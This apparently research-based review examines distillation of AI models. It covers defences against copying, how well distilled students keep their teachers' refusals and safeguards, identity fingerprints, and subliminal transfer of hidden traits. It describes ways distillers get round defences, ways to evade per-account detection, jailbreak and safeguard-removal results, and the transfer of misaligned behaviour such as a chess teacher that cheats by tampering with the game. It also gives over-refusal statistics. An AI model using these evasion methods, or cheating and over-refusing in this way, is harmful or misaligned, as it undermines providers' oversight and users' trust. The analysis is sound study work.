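Antidistillation sampling lowered an ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. When the student reweighted its data, the student and the teacher each lost about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, the teacher lost less than a point, and the student that reweighted scored 13%, compared with 15% without the defence.

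Discarding answers that contained long repetitions or foreign scripts helped far less than reweighting, with a gain of under 3 points for antidistillation sampling. Cleaning succeeded in the experiments by Libon and colleagues, but they deleted only the bad passages and kept the rest of each answer. Discarding the whole answer also throws away its sound reasoning.

To calculate the weights, the distiller needs some examples of the target task with good answers. It must also do extra work during training, although it doesn't need to know which defence the provider used.

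Allouah and colleagues found a separate problem with the trace-rewriting method. In its published GSM8K training data, the median length of the reasoning falls from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces have five words or fewer. This explains why students trained on these traces did little better than students trained on answers alone. On these problems, the provider would also be withholding the reasoning rather than obscuring it. The method's favourable readability scores came from MATH solutions, so they don't show how customers would judge traces this short.

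### Training the student further

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier evaluations of defences stopped before the reinforcement learning that usually follows distillation.

Distillation and reinforcement learning improve a student in different ways. In the experiments without a defence, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after distillation, 24.3% after reinforcement learning and 30.5% after both. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the student already does sometimes. If the student solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success to learn from, but if it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is under 2%. Distillation can raise the student's success rate before reinforcement learning begins, and even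 flawed text might raise it enough for reinforcement learning to work.

Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three levels, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. They distilled the altered answers into a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same questions. They repeated the experiment at the two milder levels with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests.

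| Text used for distillation | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher down 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher down 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher down 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

For the smaller student, the gap between unaltered and mildly altered text disappeared. But the student trained with reinforcement learning alone, without distillation, did almost as well, so on average even the unaltered text had contributed very little by the end. One of the three tests, Minerva Math, gives better evidence that the mildly altered text was as useful as the original. Students trained on either text all reached about 39% on it, compared with 36.9% for reinforcement learning alone.

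The Llama results suggest the opposite. Distilling from unaltered text raised the student's score after reinforcement learning by 3.6 points, while distilling from either altered version left the student worse off than no distillation at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may have had a worse teacher, but that would still protect the provider. However, weaker perturbations had no clear effect on the Llama student, and a provider is unlikely to accept the 10% loss in its own model's performance that came with the stronger ones. The paper's title is therefore too strong for antidistillation sampling, which clearly failed with one very small student but worked with a larger one when the provider's model was weakened substantially.

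### Are summaries enough?

Summarised reasoning matters more in practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use it. Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from three commercial models, including their reasoning summaries. It scored 52% to 55% on GSM8K, compared with 3% for a student trained only on questions and answers. On MATH, the summaries raised accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, from 11% with questions and answers alone.

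Summaries look more useful for distillation when the student is then trained with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues trained Llama students of the same size either on a teacher's full reasoning or on material derived from its summaries and final answers. The students trained on full reasoning did better at first. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed about equally on the harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a student trained without distillation. A control experiment indicated that the benefit came from the information in the summaries.

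The result held for an open teacher, whose full reasoning was available, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose hidden reasoning the researchers obtained through a flaw they disclosed to the providers. They also tested Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full reasoning to compare with its summaries. On easier problems, students trained on the summaries sometimes did slightly worse. A second round of training with the open teacher removed that difference but created a small gap on the tests overall.

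A summary keeps the steps that make a solution understandable, and a student model needs those same steps to start solving similar problems. Leaving them out would hinder a researcher trying to follow a proof as much as a distiller trying to copy the skill. Summaries can still keep passwords and other private data in the hidden reasoning from reaching the user.

All the students trained with reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. A large student's earlier training might already cover most of what a summary contains, or the student might require exactly the details that the summary leaves out. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because software can check the answers. Tests can check programs too, but advice and essays have no comparable check, so a distiller might find it harder to repair damage in those areas.

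### Anthropic's own test

Anthropic described a test of its defences in section 5.1.1 of its August 2026 Risk Report. The report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines a distillation attack as systematically collecting a model's transcripts without authorisation to train another model, while getting around controls such as regional restrictions.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report of the same name, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the distiller collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the student improves on tests of agentic work in areas Anthropic considers high-risk (coding, offensive cybersecurity and biology). The academic experiments in this section used between about 5,000 and 10,000 examples, so they are near the lower end of what Anthropic would count.

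Anthropic tested two defences. The first is the summarised reasoning it has used by default since Claude Opus 4. The second shortens what Claude writes between actions, much like the feature in the leaked Claude Code source. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrases any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens. As of mid-July, Anthropic used the two together only on Claude Fable 5. A bug weakened the second defence on one service for a few days after launch.

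To measure the defences' effect, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced the students' gains in coding and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed. This test covers agent work, which distillers particularly want and the academic studies leave out. Neither commentary quantifies the reduction, and Javaheri and colleagues note that the test ended before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

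### Higher costs and patterns across requests

A defence that a distiller can overcome may still be worth having if it makes copying slower or more expensive. A distiller that has to send twice as many requests pays twice as much and gives the provider twice as much activity to notice. For a campaign the size of MiniMax's, that would mean another 13 million exchanges. If the distiller decides that training on the altered text is worse than not using it at all, it loses whatever it would have gained from the original text.

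But most of the extra work takes few resources. Deleting repetitions takes almost none, and Javaheri and colleagues expect processing summaries to take far fewer than the reinforcement learning that follows. Antidistillation sampling also burdens the provider, nearly tripling the time needed to generate an answer. None of these studies measures how many weeks or dollars a defence would add for a large distiller, so the argument from delay is plausible but untested. It is strongest for summaries, which customers already accept, and weakest for methods that make answers wrong.

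Javaheri and colleagues think detecting patterns across many requests is more promising. A single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a student or a distiller, but Anthropic found the February distillation campaigns against its models partly because similar prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of a distiller's. A single flag is weak evidence. Over 700 requests, the average per account in those campaigns, an ordinary account would collect about 7 flags and a distilling account about 21. Only about one in 80,000 ordinary accounts would reach 21 by chance. If the distiller spreads the work over ten times as many accounts, each makes 70 requests and collects about two flags, and 16% of ordinary accounts would collect at least that many over the same number of requests. The provider then has to work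 out which accounts belong together.

Real customers also vary more than they do in this calculation. A tutoring company that sends only mathematics problems could be flagged repeatedly. Detection across requests also requires the provider to keep records, which some business customers have paid to avoid. Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to catch cyberattacks and weapons development that unfold over many requests. The same records could help reveal distillation.

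This approach could catch distillers who use the teacher only to grade their student's work. Altering the teacher's prose would achieve little against them. Javaheri and colleagues think current systems mostly discover campaigns after they have happened, although Google says it recognised one attempt in real time. Until detection improves, Javaheri and colleagues think blocking particular subjects is easier to justify than altering every answer. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions frustrated a rival that wanted to copy its skills in that field.

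## What does a student learn from refusals?

The teacher's refusals appear in the distiller's data like any other response. Fine-tuning on them makes the student more likely to decline similar requests. If the distiller deletes them first, the student doesn't learn the withheld answers or learn to decline such requests.

Some refusals leave little text for a student to copy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a request can be stopped: a classifier that checks the request, a refusal written by the model, and a filter on the finished answer. On a set of 97 harmful prompts, a classifier stopped 18.6% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 before or during the reply. A student can imitate the model's written refusals, but it can't acquire the classifier, because that is separate software.

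Refusals enter the training data only if the distiller's prompts provoke them. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse almost every time. Students fine-tuned on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained to match the teachers' logits could inherit substantially more. The security company Penligent describes a study in which the AI firm CTGT used a DeepSeek model to improve a student's reasoning about finance. The teacher's selective handling of sensitive prompts did not measurably carry over. A distiller who collects mostly code or mathematics will probably transfer few of the teacher's refusals to the student.

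### Keeping the refusals

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on refusals deliberately. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned three open models on its replies. They then tested the students on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, with another model judging the answers. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of those prompts. The table shows each student's percentage of unsafe answers.

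| Student | Before training | Trained on all replies | Trained on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on a safer model's replies made none of the students safer. Llama's small drop in safety could be chance, but the drops for Gemma and Qwen recurred when the researchers repeated the training. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

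Only 57.2% of o1-mini's replies were plain refusals. Another 33.1% were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary answers, which engage with a sensitive request but stay safe, such as a careful discussion of controversial history. A student that copies these may learn to engage with dangerous requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. The last column of the table shows an improvement when the student trains only on plain refusals, which fits this explanation. But using only those refusals also cut the training data to about 16,000 examples, which might account for some of the improvement.

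A low rate of unsafe answers can also hide excessive refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that students of reasoning models refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Yet the students declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining is often the right response. These comparisons don't include the teachers' refusal rates, so the students may have developed the habit in training rather than copied it from their teachers.

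A student doesn't always learn its teacher's over-refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher's internal calculations until the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students trained with that teacher did not over-refuse. This method requires control of the teacher's internals, which an API customer doesn't have.

### Filtering them out

A distiller who wants a more helpful model may delete refusals from the training data. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested the effect of training on data that contains none. They collected answers to ordinary medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 25,000 of them, for about $12. They then gave the models 50 dangerous prompts, such as a request for a forged prescription.

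The student gave unsafe responses to 86% of these prompts, compared with 46% for the same Llama model before training. Training had therefore removed some of the model's existing caution. A likely reason is that every training example begins by answering the question, which makes a helpful opening more probable whatever the request. The experiment provides less evidence about inheritance from the teacher, because Meditron gave unsafe responses to 66% of the prompts and had few safeguards to pass on.

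Fine-tuning can do this damage without a teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small chat models on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions with human-written answers. Some students learned only from those answers, while others also learned to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety tests.

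| Student and test | Before training | Human answers only | Human answers and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

In half of the rows, the human answers alone did slightly more damage than the combination. The teacher clearly increased the damage for Llama on HarmBench. The data format also had a large effect. These students trained with a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers during distillation, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 19.2% instead of 51.4%.

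*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) attributes more of the effect to the teacher. It compares small distilled models with controls fine-tuned on human answers to the same prompts, testing both on stereotype questions that a model can decline to answer. The distilled models lost more of their original refusals than the controls did. Their new answers contradicted the stereotype almost as often as they supported it, so most of the change was a greater tendency to answer.

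### Do distilled models keep their safeguards?

In its February report, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer". The Frontier Model Forum similarly writes that distilled models learn little, if any, of their source's safety training.

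The experiments support only the narrower claim that safeguards don't transfer automatically. Students trained on harmless answers usually became less cautious. Training on all of o1-mini's replies made none of its three students safer. Training on the plain refusals alone made two of them safer but left Gemma less safe than before. A distiller can still train a student to be safe. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used analyses written by strong teachers to train a 7-billion-parameter student to resist attacks, and stronger teachers produced safer students. Students trained on the same text would lose the same safeguards whether or not the distillation was authorised.

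NIST, the US standards agency, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for a US reference model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted to develop software exploits and its safeguards did not prevent it. The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable.

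Weak safeguards are also common in models that nobody has accused of illicit distillation. On the RefusalBench leaderboard, which covers biology, Z.AI's GLM-5 refused 9% of dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses), while Claude Opus 4.6 refused all of them. GLM-5 clearly hasn't inherited Claude's tendency to refuse, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super refused only 7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 17%, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence that distillation removed safeguards. Claude also refused 33% of the harmless prompts, and GLM-5 refused none, so part of the difference between them is Claude's over-refusal.

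Other tests contradict the idea that these models have no safeguards. The cloud company Ubicloud found that Moonshot's Kimi effectively tied with Claude on well-known safety benchmarks. CAISI, the American institute, found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Moonshot is very unlikely to have picked up that pattern from Claude by accident. Developers can also use a teacher to write the refusals they want. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

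A finished model's safeguards therefore depend heavily on what its developer does after distillation. None of these evaluations compares a commercial model with a version trained without the teacher's text, so they can't isolate the effect of distillation.

### Do refusals give the teacher away?

A model that declines in Claude's usual words may have learned them from Claude. The wording can be quite uniform. In *RefusalBench*, the paper behind the biology leaderboard, 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals fell under the same reason code, which is consistent with a small set of stock templates. Short, repeated phrases should be easy for a student to learn, but they are also easy for a distiller to find and delete, so their absence is only weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled from Claude.

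Some models name another company as their maker. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 responding to attempted jailbreaks by declining to role-play and then identifying itself as Claude. The paper interprets this as a sign that Qwen-Max had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer under persistent questioning. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that claimed a false identity mostly said they came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

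People have posted huge numbers of chatbot answers online, including refusals and statements such as "I am ChatGPT", so a model trained on web pages can learn these without its developer ever querying the API of the company that made the chatbot. The companies that models most often name are also among those whose chatbots people discuss and quote most.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Newer reasoning models in the same study almost always gave the right family name. In *Just Ask*, Baidu's ERNIE gave the name "OpenCore AI", a claim the paper calls idiosyncratic. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) showed that a system prompt can also make a model claim a false identity, though some models occasionally contradicted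 the prompt.

The tests also do a poor job of ranking known students. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT outputs, yet the model did not get the highest score on the identity test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*.

As with a teacher's other natural habits, these studies don't establish how often a model that never trained on collected answers would make the same mistake. If students of Claude called themselves Claude 40% of the time and other models did so 20% of the time, seeing a model call itself Claude would only double the odds that it was a student. Comparing a suspected student with its earlier version, as Rawat and colleagues did, would help here too.

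Which requests a model refuses might be harder to fake than how it words its refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a Llama student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 sometimes settled whether to refuse in the first sentence of its reasoning. Similar opening sentences led to consistently different outcomes, and the same patterns appeared in a Qwen student of R1. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that imitating reasoning may produce such shallow decisions, in which case the pattern could appear in students of any teacher.

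Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, look inside the model instead. Their fingerprint takes three steps:

1. At each layer, average the model's internal state over many harmful prompts, and subtract the average over harmless ones.
2. Scale each difference to the same length, then average the results over the middle layers.
3. Compare the resulting direction with that of a known model, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated.

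The method correctly identified the family of all 76 modified models tested, including merged and fine-tuned ones. Independently trained models scored below 0.1 against each other. A Llama-based student of DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against four other Llama derivatives, so distillation had weakened the match but not removed it.

But that score links the student to Meta's Llama, whose weights it started from, and wouldn't identify R1, the teacher that generated its training text. The fingerprint also requires the suspect model's weights, so it can't replace a keyed watermark for a provider that sees only that model's answers.

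### Withholding a whole subject

Anthropic's September report describes a case where safeguards seem to have obstructed distillation. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.AI) wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. Its researchers turned public records of software vulnerabilities into practice challenges and tried to get solutions from Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable's cyber safeguards made the attempt less effective until Zhipu gave up.

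Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic mentions "safeguards" but doesn't say how many requests ended in a written refusal and how many a classifier blocked. It also reports no measurement of what GLM 5.3 learned. The case is evidence that withholding answers can lead a distiller to switch to another teacher, but it doesn't show that withholding them keeps the student from learning the skill.

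Kimi K3 may be an example of the resulting gap. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests. This would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on cyber ones. However, Chinese models have trailed US ones on cyber tests since at least early 2025, and the institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the comparison. The score alone doesn't show whether Kimi K3 lacked these answers in training or is a weaker model in general.

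Refusing all requests on a subject, unlike altering every answer, leaves the distiller with nothing to repair. Suppose a distiller collects 10,000 answers about exploits and the provider has spoiled 2,000 of them. The distiller can clean those, ask again, or give more weight to the 8,000 good ones. If the provider refuses all 10,000 requests, none of these methods will produce a solution. Reinforcement learning could still teach the skill, since software can check whether an exploit works, but the student must first succeed occasionally on its own.

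Disturbing every answer affects all customers, while refusing advanced cyber requests leaves other answers intact but blocks people who defend networks as well as those who attack them. A customer who is refused knows it and can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it.

A student can also gain skill in a refused subject from answers about other subjects. Much of a model's ability to find vulnerabilities is general skill in coding and reasoning, which providers want to sell. Anthropic says its research found that distillation from a frontier model can help a student achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It doesn't publish the size of the effect. If the effect is large, a provider could refuse every question about exploits and still teach a student part of the skill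 through ordinary programming answers.

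## Can outputs pass on traits that nobody put there?

Ordinary programming answers can help a student write exploits because the two subjects overlap. But a student can also pick up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too, although nobody had put the preference into the numbers.

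### Owls in the numbers

The experiment has four steps:

1. Give a copy of a model a trait, usually through a system prompt telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have this teacher continue short lists of random numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

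*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned a teacher to behave harmfully across many subjects. Its students took on some of this behaviour from numbers alone, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

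Training on thousands of number lists might change a model's behaviour whatever the teacher's traits, so these studies also train control students on lists from a teacher without the trait. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used such controls to study a teacher that cheated at chess. In the test, a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on the cheating teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the control students.

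Skills can transfer in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%.

The letter-counting student learned from text alone, as an API customer would. The chess students also saw the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Access to probabilities mattered a lot in a third experiment, where the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that saw its probabilities on 90,000 number lists answered those prompts in French 23.5% of the time. A student that saw only the numbers needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered in French, and it never did so more than 17% of the time.

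Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer from OpenAI's GPT models to Alibaba's Qwen. Dubiński and colleagues trained an Nvidia Nemotron student on the letter-counting Qwen teacher's answers. The student scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. It reached 80.9% when they trained it on counting directly.

### Why shared weights matter

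A theorem from Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If a student starts with the weights the teacher had before learning the trait, one small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts.

Suppose the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ_T be the small change in the teacher's weights when it learned the trait, and let J be the matrix describing how much each weight affects the outputs on the training prompts.

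1. The teacher's new outputs differ from the student's by about J Δ_T.
2. One training step changes the student's weights by Δ_S = η Jᵀ(J Δ_T), where η is the size of the step.
3. Multiply each weight's change in the student by its change in the teacher, and add up the results:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if the trait didn't affect these outputs, doesn't move along that direction at all. If the teacher's own change was a small step toward the trait, a positive total means the student also takes on a little of the trait.

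Suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, a and b, both zero, and the model's output on some unrelated prompt is 3a − b. Learning the trait raises the teacher's a by 0.2 and its b by 0.1, so its output rises to 0.5. Training the student on that output raises its a in proportion to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and lowers its b in proportion to 0.5. Although b moves the wrong way, the student moves in the teacher's direction overall, because multiplying each of its changes by the teacher's change in the same weight and adding the results gives 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, which is positive. If the student were built differently, with an output of −2a + b, training on the same target would change its weights in proportion to −1 and +0.5. The total would then be −0.15, so the student would move away from the teacher.

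The theorem covers one very small training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether training keeps pulling the student toward the teacher over many steps. They used a small image classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

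The student then read real digits correctly 55% of the time on average, where chance is 10%. At 78% of the training steps, the direction that improved its imitation also slightly improved its digit reading. The average cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was under 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part of each step, the student imitated the extra outputs as well as before but its accuracy fell to 10%, so these small overlaps had added up over many steps to produce nearly all of the effect.

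The theorem gives the direction of the student's movement but not its size, which can be close to zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested ordinary networks that had learned both to read digits and to recognise clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's digit outputs. Networks of the kind commonly used for images passed on almost none of the confusion, even though teacher and student had started from the same weights.

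### Which tokens carry the trait?

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), traced the signal in language models to a small number of tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would continue most number lists the same way. At a few positions, which the researchers call divergence tokens, their preferences lead them to different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the student's training eliminated the effect, according to a summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

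This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a choice between two numbers leads to a preference for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. They found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its internal state with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. Students acquired almost none of the trait when the researchers removed this vector while the teacher generated its numbers, but they did acquire it when the vector was used instead of the prompt.

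On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also nudges unrelated choices, such as which number comes next, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the nudges. A student with the same weights can reproduce the nudges most easily by learning the vector, so it picks up the preference for cats too. In a model with different weights, the same numbers don't correspond to the same vector. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo, an open model, with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same traits.

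The explanation also predicts which traits will pass on. Among 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer the ones whose vectors changed the original model's stated preference. Four animals had vectors with no effect, and students learned no preference for any of them. But the explanation is incomplete, since cancelling the student's vector removed only somewhat more than half of its new preference. It also fits skills less well. When counts were higher than those in training, a model given the best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find for counting letters got no answers right, while their strongest student got 11.1% right.

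### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nearly all of this evidence came from student models fine-tuned with LoRA. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues reported that the effect depends on LoRA. Transfer rose with LoRA rank up to a point, then fell, and it disappeared when they updated every weight. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of a particular way of training.

Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this pattern came from two experimental choices. One was that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly and the rise-and-fall pattern disappeared.

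The other choice was the amount of data. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained by full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, named cats 3% of the time, while one trained with a rank-1 LoRA did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, every method transferred the preference strongly, including full fine-tuning. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists forty times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with plenty of capacity and few examples can memorise them. A tight limit on capacity or a large supply of new examples would make it easier to learn what the examples have in common, here the teacher's preference.

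LoRA strengthens hidden transfer but isn't necessary for it. These figures show the effect near its strongest, because the researchers report each student at the learning rate that transferred the most of the trait. They also tried choosing the rate at which the student best predicted new number lists, as a developer who knew nothing about the trait might. Preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

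Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's standard system prompt in place. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tested the student without the system prompt could conclude that nothing had transferred.

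### Transfer between different models

Evidence from late 2026 weakens the claim that teacher and student must share a base model for a trait to pass between them. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, clearly above its starting rate of 0 in 1,000.

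In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested separately the effects of things two models can share. They used families of small open models that differ in their random weights before pretraining, the order of the pretraining text, or both. They also retrained two models to vary only the weights. For each pairing, they trained many students on number lists under different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more than every control student did. Chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of students in that group.

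| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because the models in the second row had diverged during pretraining. The theorem guarantees transfer when its condition is met but doesn't rule it out otherwise, and in the table the effect shrinks sharply but doesn't disappear. A few students with different initial weights and text order gained far more than the median, up to 61 points. But Tang and colleagues note that their strongest results between different Pythia models often required training the student for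 so long that its general command of language suffered.

Traits pass between model families more easily through written answers than through numbers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a teacher's liking for a country, religion or public figure reached students from several other families through filtered answers to everyday questions. Clues left in the meaning of the answers may explain much of this. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the answers meant to carry a preference for Catholicism still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". Students trained on a differently filtered version named Catholicism about half as often. If readers or a better filter can find such clues, the student is learning from the content in the ordinary way.

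### Hidden traits and watermarks compared

A student learns a watermark and a hidden trait through the same training process, by matching choices that look arbitrary. With a watermark, a rule based on the secret key and the last few tokens produces those choices, so the whole pattern is in the text and any model can learn it. But the text holds only a side effect of a hidden trait, and the student needs internal connections similar to the teacher's to get from that side effect back to the trait.

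| | Watermark | Hidden trait |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The provider adds it deliberately, with a key | The teacher's own weights or instructions produce it |
| Student with a different base | Learns it readily | Usually learns little or nothing |
| Where it appears in the student | Mainly in text like the training data | In subjects the training data never touched |
| Higher LoRA rank | Stronger | Weaker, unless there is a lot of data |
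| More distinct training examples | Stronger | Stronger |
| Test for it | Count the favoured tokens, with a known error rate | Look for the trait itself, if anyone knows what it is |

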